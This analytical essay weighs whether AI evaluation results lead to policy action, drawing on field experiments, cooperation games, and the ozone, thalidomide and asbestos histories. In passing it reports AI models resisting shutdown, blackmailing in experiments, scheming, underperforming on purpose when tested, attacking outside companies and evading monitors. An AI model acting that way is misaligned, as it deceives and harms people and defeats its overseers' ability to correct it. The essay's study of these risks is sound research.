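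The FRONTIER Act will be an early test of whether evidence about AI can create new powers to act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him, in which case the bill would lose its Republican co-author. That same month, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Nobody has shown that METR's report prompted the audit requirement, but if Congress passes the requirement and cites that work, a research finding will have helped shape a federal power for the first time.

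## What do other fields show about evidence and the power to use it?

The first laws on frontier AI are so recent that nobody can say how much research contributed to them, but other fields have longer records. In one case, economists chose at random which officials to offer evidence, which let them measure the difference it made.

### Officials who could act on the evidence

Brazilian mayors have considerable legal power over local policy, including tax collection. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were going to a national convention in late 2016. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about research on tax reminder letters. Several trials had found that such letters get more people to pay. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15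 to 24 months later and asked whether they sent reminders.

About 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group adopted the policy. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points. Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, then adjusted for the fact that only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so the result doesn't just reflect how keen the attending mayors were. For every 100 mayors invited, about four adopted a policy they would not otherwise have had. The 10-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 21 points.

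This counts against the idea that people in power already know what they need to. But the letters were cheap, uncontroversial and good for the town's finances, and most of the mayors who attended and weren't already using them still didn't start. Hjort and colleagues add that recommending the letters without presenting any research might have worked as well.

In a separate experiment, 764 local officials read results from studies of early childhood programmes. They gave larger studies more weight, but much less extra weight than the difference in size justified. A Colombian study about 11 times as large as a Jamaican one got less than twice the weight. If officials read AI evaluations the same way, a far more thorough test may persuade them only slightly more than a quick one.

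### Why routines mattered more than results

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied officials who had produced the evidence themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that helps governments test small changes in how they communicate. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter about unpaid fines. City staff helped design the letters, and the cities dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began. Years later, DellaVigna and colleagues asked every department whether it had adopted a version it had tested. Departments had done so after 20 of the 73 trials (27%).

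| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The new version did no better, or did worse | 25% |
| It did better, but not by a statistically significant amount | 25% |
| It did significantly better | 30% |
| The city already sent a message of this kind | 67% (14 of 21) |
| The city sent the message for the first time in the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |

The strength of the evidence had little overall effect on whether cities adopted a message, but having an existing mailing made a difference of 55 percentage points. Researchers and practitioners who forecast the results predicted a difference of only 11 points. Cities dropped two new messages that had improved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

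Results did matter in the 21 trials where a routine already existed. Cities adopted 90% of the versions that did significantly better and 45% of the others. Changing the wording of a letter that goes out every year is easy, but a new letter needs somebody to find staff and set up a process. DellaVigna and colleagues therefore blame organisational inertia. They estimate that the cities got only about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every version that worked.

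Nobody assigned the existing mailings at random, so the departments that had them may have been better run. But the gap was just as large between trials in the same city and for emails that cost almost nothing to send. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city officials what would help them adopt successful messages, the officials put leaders making them a priority first and rated stronger evidence among the least useful.

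In 22% of cases, city staff also reported using the idea elsewhere or running further trials of their own, and this was more common after a significant result. That fits the defenders' argument that findings can be useful outside the decision they were meant for, although the figure relies on what staff chose to mention.

The critics' account of AI has two parts, evidence and the power to use it. These cities had both, but most of the time they did nothing. A regulator with a new legal power may be in the same position as a city with a new letter. The European Commission had no established procedure for the July attacks, which may help explain its slow response, while OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts gives its staff a routine to follow. Evaluators may therefore get more from a test if its result feeds into a decision that somebody already has to make, such as a release review. The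 comparison is limited because developers can have much stronger reasons than inertia to ignore a warning, such as the risk of losing billions, which no city faced when changing a letter.

### When does evidence help rivals cooperate?

A mayor can act alone, but developers and governments may hold back only if others do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this problem with a game in which ten players must jointly avoid a disaster. The rules are:

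- Each player has €11 to spend on poker chips, and another €20 that they can't spend.
- Each player can buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group.
- Every chip contributed pays €0.05 to each of the ten players.
- If the group contributes fewer chips than a threshold, every player loses €15.
- Before contributing, players propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither is binding.

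Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips. If each of the ten players contributes 15, each ends up with €32.50. If nobody contributes, each gets €16. A player who gives nothing while the other nine give 15 each gets €22.75, because the group misses the threshold. A player who trusts the others to give their share therefore earns more by giving 15 too.

Now suppose a computer will pick the threshold at random from a range w chips wide. Once the group's total is within that range, an extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w. The chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to the player who buys it. The chips that matter cost €1, so buying them is worthwhile only if w is below about 15.8. With a wider range, each player does better by letting others pay, even though the group would gain if everyone contributed fully.

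Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction on 500 students, with ten groups for each version of the game:

| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
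| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty but brought no group to safety. Narrowing it further, to 10, brought four groups to safety, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Players also kept their promises far more often when the range was narrow, because each could see that the others had a reason to keep theirs.

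Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. In the 2012 experiment, all ten groups avoided disaster when they knew the threshold but knew only that missing it would cost them between €10 and €20.

Evidence may therefore barely help cooperation until it is precise enough, and then help a great deal. This makes early research hard to value, because a series of studies that each narrow the uncertainty a little could look useless until one makes agreement possible, or could stop short of that point and never help cooperation. The result also suggests that rival developers may gain more from learning which capability is too dangerous to release than from better estimates of how many people a catastrophe would kill. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" about whether its models had crossed a threshold is the kind of uncertainty that ruined cooperation in the game.

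The students had some advantages over AI developers. They all accepted that the threshold existed, and they all stood to lose the same amount, whereas developers disagree about both points.

Evidence about AI would also arrive after the competition had begun. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds. Players in three of the four versions began by knowing only that the threshold was somewhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups got a warning that narrowed the range. Hurlstone and colleagues then counted how many groups had contributed at least $120, the middle of every range:

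| What the groups knew | Groups reaching $120 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway through | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway through | 70% |

The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. Only 20% of the groups with that warning contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although it would have cost each player just $22 of their $40.

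### Three histories

Laboratory players can't pass laws or set up agencies, so they can't show how evidence and institutions develop together. Ozone, thalidomide and asbestos each show a different order of events, and they resemble AI in different ways:

| | Who had to act | Cost of stopping | Time taken | How visible the harm was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Many governments, but few large producers | Moderate, and falling as substitutes appeared | 13 years from hypothesis to agreed cuts | Instruments could measure the loss |
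| Thalidomide in the US | One agency | Low, since other sedatives existed | 18 months of delay, with no launch | Unusual injuries, apparent at birth |
| Asbestos in Britain | Government, against a large industry | High, since it was cheap and widely used | 100 years from warning to the decision to ban | Disease decades after exposure |
| Frontier AI | Few developers, several governments | High, since it is the developers' main product | Days or weeks for temporary limits | Some attacks found quickly, others hard to trace |

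### Ozone: assessment and treaty grew together

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to cut their use of CFCs by about half by the end of the century. It also required governments to review the limits at least every four years based on expert assessments, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs.

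The 1987 agreement was too weak to solve the problem, but it scheduled meetings at which governments had to consider each new finding. Existing mailings gave the American cities the same advantage. Action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to a United Nations estimate cited in slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013).

Several scholars dispute the popular version of this story, in which scientists found the danger and governments responded. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), points out that scientists had not yet established the cause of the Antarctic ozone loss when negotiators met in Montreal. She argues that the people who interpreted and framed the science for governments strongly influenced the outcome. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), emphasise DuPont, the largest producer,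 which stood to benefit from international limits because it was well placed to sell substitutes.

Barrett and Dannenberg credit the treaty's design, especially its restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. If a country loses more from such restrictions than it gains by continuing to pollute, it will want to join as long as enough others do. This makes the problem similar to the game with a known threshold, without anyone having to find out exactly where the danger starts.

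Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives expert assessment more credit than these accounts do. But he stresses both the science of the danger and the panels in which industry specialists worked out how to end each use of CFCs. If he is right, evidence about how to stop cheaply can matter as much as evidence that stopping is necessary. An AI equivalent would be a study of how many harmless requests a filter blocks and what it costs to run, from which a regulator could learn what it can reasonably demand.

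AI, like CFCs, has few leading producers, so an agreement among a small number of companies and governments could cover most of the activity. However, CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and frontier developers, unlike DuPont, have no substitute product to sell. Customs officers can also intercept a shipment of CFCs more easily than they can block access to a model over the internet. Any country with the right instruments could measure ozone, whereas outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. A 13-year response would also be far too slow for AI, because developers replace their leading models several times a year.

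### Thalidomide: the power came first

After a poisonous liquid antibiotic killed more than 100 people, a 1938 American law required drug companies to show regulators that new medicines were safe. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe. The application would take effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept declaring it incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time.

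Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. She thought the company's data were poor, and after reading a British report of nerve damage in patients, she asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company couldn't show that it was. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severely malformed babies, and Richardson-Merrell dropped its American application the following March. By common estimates, thalidomide injured around 10,000 children worldwide.

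Weak evidence was enough because the law required the company to prove safety, so any gap in the data delayed the sale. Most AI law works the other way. The European Commission, for instance, has to substantiate its concern about a systemic risk before it can request measures to reduce that risk, so a gap in the data favours release. If the law required the developer in the invented example to withhold any untested system, the developer would have a reason to pay for a good test, because the test could justify a release.

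The disaster then led Congress to widen the FDA's power. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mostly over prices, and his bill was in trouble until newspapers published Kelsey's story in July 1962. The law Congress passed that October ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

Evidence of a disaster can lead to a law that would not have prevented it. The 1962 law required proof that drugs were effective, but thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the old safety law had already kept it off the American market. Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA reviewers had begun to consider effectiveness during the 1950s, so the 1962 law partly confirmed what they were already doing. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new rules had sharply reduced the number of new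 drugs and brought patients little benefit.

The FDA could protect the whole country without anyone else's agreement, because a sedative kept off American shelves can't harm many Americans. Keeping an AI model off the American market would protect Americans less, because a model released abroad can still help someone attack an American hospital. The FDA's control also had a gap, since checks at release don't prevent harm during testing. Richardson-Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials, and some American babies were born with the same injuries. AI agents likewise attacked outside companies while their developers were still testing them.

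Kelsey's delay also worked because patients in other countries were taking the drug, and their injuries provided the decisive evidence in the meantime. A government that holds back an AI model may similarly learn from accidents elsewhere, but only if those accidents are small enough to recover from and somebody can trace them to the model.

### Asbestos: a century of warnings

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles were sharp and "glass-like" under a microscope. Britain decided in 1998 to ban white asbestos, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, and the European Union did so a year later. In between, industry used more asbestos than ever, with use in Western Europe and North America peaking in the 1970s, according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety.

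The warning came from a government official, and the government could have acted on it. Britain introduced dust controls in parts of the industry in 1931, after an official study found lung disease among asbestos workers. Gee and Greenberg record in *Asbestos* that Thomas Legge, formerly the chief medical inspector of factories, wrote in 1934 that opportunities for discovering and preventing the disease "were badly missed". Parliament could have gone further at any point in the next 60 years. As in the American cities, evidence and legal power together were not enough.

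Part of the explanation is that asbestos companies funded research and suppressed it when the findings were bad, according to *Climate change*, an opinion article by the British Safety Council. Another part is that asbestos diseases take a long time to develop. A surgeon who had been exposed to asbestos dust in tunnels under a London hospital died of an asbestos cancer at 47, and his family won £1.15 million in compensation in 2000. Europeana's *Catastrophic collateral damage* reports that, because of this delay, deaths were expected to keep rising even after Europe's full ban in 2005.

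Historians disagree about how much officials and companies should have done. Geoffrey Tweedale, in *Magic Mineral to Killer Dust* (2000), accuses the leading British manufacturer of putting its business ahead of its workers' health. Peter Bartrip, in *The Way from Dusty Death* (2001), defends the company and its regulators against judgements made with hindsight. Deane's observation established that the dust was harmful, but doctors did not firmly link asbestos to lung cancer until the 1950s. The European Environment Agency accepts that regulators must weigh the harm of restricting innovation too much against the harm of permitting too much. Even so, it finds many cases in which people ignored both early warnings and "loud and late" ones.

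AI developers also control most of the evidence about their products. They are easier to watch than the asbestos industry was, because there are only a few of them and their models haven't been built into the walls of schools and houses. Removing an AI system will still be expensive for businesses that depend on it, so acting on a warning costs least before the system is widely used.

A legal power can also fail when using it requires more proof than an agency can supply. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products. Two years later a federal court overturned most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that less burdensome rules would be inadequate. The court did not find that asbestos was safe. The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft bill could create the same difficulty for regulators.

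## Should the effort go into campaigning or safety techniques instead?

Britain left most of its evidence on asbestos unused for decades, and anyone choosing where to put money or a career in AI safety has to ask whether evaluation results will also go unused. One alternative is to campaign to give institutions the power they lack. Another is direct safety research, which might make AI systems safer without waiting for institutions to act.

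### The case against evaluations

In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) argues that the testing done by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute is harmful and should perhaps stop. Apollo assumes that regulations require outside audits and action on the results. Alfour replies that no such regulation exists, so people who worry about human extinction should be campaigning for it. He argues that evaluations instead attract the money and talent that a campaign needs. They also leave the public to prove that a system is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove that it is safe. He adds that evaluators cannot object because they depend on developers for access.

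Alfour advises ControlAI, a group that tries to inform lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he argues that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or what it would take to prevent it. He complains that other organisations act as if the difficulty were persuasion, and so worry too much about looking respectable. When he used Google to search the evaluators' websites for "extinction", he found no results from the British institute, one from Apollo and two from METR.

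Alfour has a stake in the answer. His post recommends ControlAI as a better use of the money, and according to ControlAI's profile page, *Gabriel Alfour*, he helped found the group. He is open about his role as an adviser, and evaluators have the same kind of stake in defending evaluations.

### Has an outside evaluation ever held back a model?

Alfour believes that no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to do anything, or led anyone to block, delay or restrict a model before release.

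A narrow version of this claim still holds after the events of 2026. The US government suspended Fable 5 because of Amazon's test, but the model was already on sale, and Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, isn't an independent evaluator. GPT-5.6 is the closest to a counterexample because its full launch waited for more government tests, but the government had asked for the launch to be limited before it ran them. When developers held back other models before release that year, they were acting on their own tests.

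The public record may also be incomplete. Alfour quotes Beth Barnes as saying that METR did some of its early work under non-disclosure agreements, so it had no formal permission to tell anyone about a concern. If one of those tests had delayed a release, outsiders might never have heard about it, but a defender who claims credit for hidden delays still has to show that one happened.

Readers who replied to Alfour objected that regulations do exist. One listed the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, a Texas law and South Korea's framework act. The EU's law is the closest to what Apollo had in mind, but it doesn't require the Commission to test a model or to act on the result. Alfour was wrong to say that there is no relevant regulation, but there is almost none of the kind Apollo's plan needs.

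### Do evaluators delay regulation or make it possible?

Another reader called regulation a chicken-and-egg problem because legislators find it hard to pass a rule that nobody yet knows how to implement. They could create a broad authority like the FDA and let it invent the tests later, but that takes more political will and could produce a slow bureaucracy that achieves little. A third reader thought evaluators had already solved half the problem because they know how to test models, so a law only has to require developers to cooperate.

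Anthropic's draft bill, with its registered evaluators, would work much like this. However, Britain has had expert testers since 2023 and still hasn't passed such a law. Having testers ready makes a law easier to write, but it doesn't win the votes needed to pass it. The argument also supports having a few good evaluators more strongly than having a large field of them, because a legislature needs only one workable test for each danger.

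In 2023, Oliver Habryka and others wanted to tell policymakers that AI was progressing too fast and to limit the computing power companies could use for training. Many of their colleagues preferred to develop evaluations first and attach conditional commitments to them. Habryka now thinks conditional rules found less political support than direct limits would have. Holden Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no appetite for limits on the size of training runs. He thinks the shortage of political will since then counts even more heavily against people who want a pause now.

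The laws passed so far support Karnofsky's view. California, New York and Illinois have all built on published frameworks, while the sponsors of the bill to permanently ban superintelligence have only announced it. But none of these state laws lets an official stop a dangerous model, the power both camps needed. Campaigners can also object that nobody knows what they would have achieved with the evaluators' budget.

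### How much effort did evaluations take?

Habryka's rough impression is that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety outside the companies went into plans that relied on evaluations and commitments. Another participant in the discussion thought this was too high, since groups such as Redwood Research were developing ways to reduce the risk from misaligned models. The same person thought that METR and Apollo had moved away, at least a year earlier, from the strategy Habryka described.

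Barnes disputed the claim that METR had taken many people from other safety work. She said only two or three of its current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before they joined. When someone named 14 METR staff who had been involved in the field for years, Barnes replied that several of them had come from university, policy work or grant-making.

Her answer addresses a complaint about lost safety engineers better than it addresses Alfour's complaint. A campaign could use people with policy experience even if they had never held a technical job. Alfour's argument depends on how many of METR's staff would otherwise have campaigned, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

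Whether 60% was too much also depends on how dangerous the systems already are. Take the invented AI system again. Suppose that a fund can pay for ten teams, and that developers are preparing ten such systems. Each testing team tests one system. Each campaigning team adds 0.05 to q, the chance that someone can enforce a decision to withhold, which starts at zero. The total gain is then:

| Testing teams | Campaigning teams | q | Gain if 5% of systems are dangerous | Gain if 20% are dangerous |
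|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.20 | 37 | 278 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 38 | 340 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 600 |

When 5% of systems are dangerous, tests and the power to withhold systems are useless without each other, so it is best to split the teams evenly between testing and campaigning, and putting six teams on testing does almost as well. When 20% are dangerous, the power to withhold is valuable even without tests, and it is best for every team to campaign. Alfour thinks experts have already established enough danger to justify a halt, which is consistent with his wanting hardly any evaluations.

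The calculation assumes that campaigners don't need new evidence to win, and that the tenth campaigning team achieves as much as the first. Relaxing either assumption would shift some teams back to testing. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* uses game theory to argue for a similar view, that evaluation is much less useful by itself than alongside commitments, reputation and penalties.

Campaigners also use evidence. ControlAI cites Palisade's study of models that resisted shutdown and Anthropic's blackmail experiments. One of Alfour's readers thought the money for METR and Apollo would have done more good at Palisade. That change would still fund decision-support research, but would shift money from routine measurement to striking demonstrations.

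A different reader suggested that evaluators should share information selectively. If someone new to AI hears that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe, they may relax, and later wish somebody had pushed them to take the danger seriously. But an evaluator that held back reassuring results would soon lose credibility with officials, who would then have reason to discount its warnings too.

### Who should have to prove what?

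Alfour's complaint about the burden of proof has technical support. The UK AI Security Institute says that its tests aren't comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe". Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a model's failure on a test doesn't set an upper limit, because somebody may find a better way of using the same model.

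They give an example from computer security. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. Anyone relying on the 5% figure would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

The problem is more manageable when the danger comes from people misusing a model. Evaluators then only need to draw out its abilities better than attackers can, though a hostile government may have more resources than the evaluators. But a model that pursued its own goals might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out, or do badly on purpose when it recognised a test. Developers hope that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear before dangerous ones and give them time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart see no guarantee of this, since both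 could appear together. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a global halt, but they still value evaluations as common reference points for governments negotiating rules.

If tests can't establish safety, a law requiring developers to prove it would in practice halt work on the most capable systems. Alfour would welcome that. But lawmakers who expected developers to meet the requirement with better tests would be voting for a much stronger measure than they realised.

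One of Alfour's readers replied that in common-law countries an activity is legal until somebody persuades the legislature to restrict it, so the public has to make the case for regulation whatever evaluators do. This is true of passing a law, but Alfour's complaint is about what the law should require. The American drug law of 1938 followed evidence of poisonings, yet it put the burden of proof on manufacturers. Evaluators can therefore give legislators evidence without committing themselves to a system in which the public has to prove each model dangerous.

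### Independence and credibility

Developers decide when evaluators get access and what they may disclose, and insiders told Alfour that they would lose access if they criticised a company publicly. This matches what testers told Axios in July. Alfour also points to staff who have moved between developers and evaluators, such as Barnes, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, who led the governance team at OpenAI. He wants evaluators whose culture, friendships and career prospects don't overlap with the industry's.

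A reader compared this with financial regulation, where agencies hire from Wall Street because few other people understand the markets. On this view, critics should judge evaluators by their decisions rather than by their former employers. Alfour answered that companies and their associates hide a lot, so outsiders also have to use indirect evidence.

METR's decisions in 2026 are reasonably good evidence of its independence. It publicly disputed Anthropic's risk report in May, and the company still gave it much closer access in October. But outsiders can't know how many criticisms evaluators have kept to themselves. Alfour also claims that evaluators sometimes have an incentive to side with developers against regulation, though he gives no example of one lobbying against a rule.

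Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, supports evaluations as a basis for policy but fears that they will lose political support. He identifies these dangers:

- Many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy groups that want to make evaluations compulsory. Opponents can present this as self-dealing.
- A frightening result attracts attention from the press, and it also advertises the developer's product. Both give evaluators a reason to favour tests of what a model can do over tests of what it is likely to do.
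- People read the same result in opposite ways. If a model schemes after researchers prompt it to, worried readers see a dangerous ability, and sceptics see a model following instructions.
- Each time a developer releases a model despite an alarming result, people get more used to ignoring such results.

Leicht pays most attention to the last danger. If evaluators raise concerns about a model, the developer releases it anyway and nothing bad happens, opponents of regulation can cite the episode when evaluators raise concerns about the next one. He suggests that evaluators end each set of tests with a clear recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". He says they should also state whether they are worried about this model or about where the technology is heading, so that people can judge afterwards whether the warning was a false alarm.

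He would also separate testing from advocacy by having governments or civil society groups commission tests from commercial firms. That would make the funding look better, but commercial testers need customers. If developers became those customers, they could choose lenient firms, as Apollo warned.

Some of Leicht's fears have come true. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report that found many scheming evaluations relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the report showed that evaluations use "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Yet in June 2026 Sacks defended the action the government took against Fable 5 after a test of the model's safeguards. Officials were still willing to act on a result after ignoring many earlier ones. They may have found this one easier to accept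 because it concerned hacking, which is less open to interpretation than whether a model is scheming.

### Can a demand for evidence delay action?

Opponents of regulation can also delay it by demanding evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares some calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the way tobacco and fossil fuel companies emphasised uncertainty whenever governments considered acting. S. J. Green, who helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of delay as its head of research, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

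Companies also influence what evidence exists. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise firms against writing down dangers, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. Governments that rely on developers to volunteer evidence may therefore wait a long time for it.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce that evidence.

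They list 15 such measures. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine in full and five in part, while the United States and Britain each had only one, a government institute for testing AI. California has since added incident reports and whistleblower protection.

Casper and colleagues were partly answering an article by 17 researchers who thought highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They also criticised five of the 17 for not disclosing their ties to AI companies and other technology firms. By July 2025 several of the 17 had moved closer to their critics. In a new article with other researchers, they acknowledged that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction. They now wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies tell the public more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from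 legal action. They also listed their industry ties in the article.

Some disagreement remains over marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The July article recommends that policymakers concentrate on it. Casper and colleagues warn that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculative, so an opponent can always ask for a better one.

The two groups now largely agree about disclosure, but the power to pause, restrict or withdraw a model is substantive regulation. Casper and colleagues' argument therefore supports laws like SB 53 more directly than it supports the halt Alfour wants.

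Transformer proposed that anyone who sincerely asks for evidence should be able to say what evidence would be enough. Legislators could write that trigger into an if-then rule straight away. If they waited until a model had met it, passing a law might take another two years. Someone who refuses to name any trigger may simply not want regulation.

### Does direct safety research avoid the problem?

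These arguments still apply to direct safety research. Engineers can add a filter to a model without asking a legislature, but somebody has to pay for it. The invented system, with its 5% chance of danger, causes an average harm of 50 per release, so a filter that prevents half of this is worth 25 to society. If the developer counts only a quarter of the harm, the filter is worth only 6.25 to it.

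That developer will install a filter that costs 5 out of self-interest, and society will be 20 better off. It will refuse one that costs 10, although society would still gain 15. The expensive filter therefore needs somebody with the power to require it, just as a warning needs somebody with the power to act on it. Researchers who cut the cost from 10 to 5 do slightly more good than a law that makes the developer install the expensive version.

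Real developers face the same choice. OpenAI extended its costly monitoring only after the Hugging Face attack, and Karnofsky credits Anthropic's original policy for the company's defences against jailbreaks. In both cases, it took an incident or a commitment to get the developer to pay for a technique.

A filter, too, can fail if criminals switch to a rival's unfiltered model. But other developers can adopt a safety technique, as they have with classifiers for biological weapons, and the less it costs, the less pressure it takes to get a reluctant rival to use it.

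Direct safety research can also serve as an excuse for projects people already wanted to do. *What just happened?* argues that advancing alignment is hard to separate from other aims, such as buying more time for alignment work later. This made it easy for people inside AI companies to convince themselves and others that such projects were good for safety. Testing whether a technique works offers some protection against this, so even a funder who prefers techniques will need to pay for some evaluations.

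### Which work pays at each level of political will?

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave partly covered in toxic slime, which releases poison gas if anyone touches it. The explorers' heat lamp, which can melt the slime safely, stands for safety progress. Their weak torch, which helps them find the slime, stands for risk evaluation. They also need to be able to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime, and this ability stands for capability restraint.

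Better information about risk is of little use to AI developers who cannot stop or change course, though they may be able to avoid a particular hazard that it reveals. Better safety techniques shorten the pause they need. Carlsmith argues that safety progress raises the level of capability a developer can handle safely and makes it easier to reach a given level safely. This is why a technique that is easy to adopt needs less political will than a pause.

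He also separates how hard it is to make AI safe, which nobody controls, from how well people respond. Cheap techniques may be enough if it is easy, but if it is very hard, developers may need years of restraint that no filter they could afford would replace.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possible responses by how much political will exists, which determines how long developers can spend on safety. The first two columns of this table describe his plans, and the last two are inferences about which work would be useful in each:

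| Political will | Time for safety work | Useful techniques | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Expensive ones, including entirely new approaches | Checks that every country is complying, and tests of when it is safe to go further |
| Plan B: the US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Ones that need large teams and long experiments | Official thresholds, and estimates of how far behind rivals are |
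| Plan C: a leading company uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Ones almost ready for use, and ways to hand safety research over to AI systems | Tests that show managers how to spend a short delay |
| Plan D: a small team inside a company, with little support | Very little | Cheap ones that the team can add itself | Quick tests that find faults the team can fix |

In 2026, the leading developers fell somewhere between Plans C and D. Most of their pauses in training lasted weeks, which is less than Plan C requires. However, Anthropic moved technical staff to safety work during its six-week delay, and OpenAI delayed its largest training run, so safety had more support than a small, isolated team would have. Greenblatt would aim most effort at Plans C and D, which favours techniques that need few resources and tests that inform decisions developers already have to make.

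Decision-support research therefore remains useful as political will falls, but to different people. Its main readers would be governments under Plan A and a few engineers under Plan D. Those engineers could do little with a report that recommends a worldwide halt, but would find one that shows how an agent got past their monitor very useful.

Campaigning is harder to place in the table because Greenblatt's plans start from a given level of political will, and campaigners try to raise it. Suppose a campaign has a one in twenty chance of moving the world from six months of safety work under Plan C to two years under Plan B. On average, it would add about four weeks, which is close to the length of the pauses developers made in 2026. A campaign that is very likely to fail can therefore be worth funding. But the extra time would reduce the danger only if researchers had techniques to develop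 during it and tests good enough to show whether the techniques worked.
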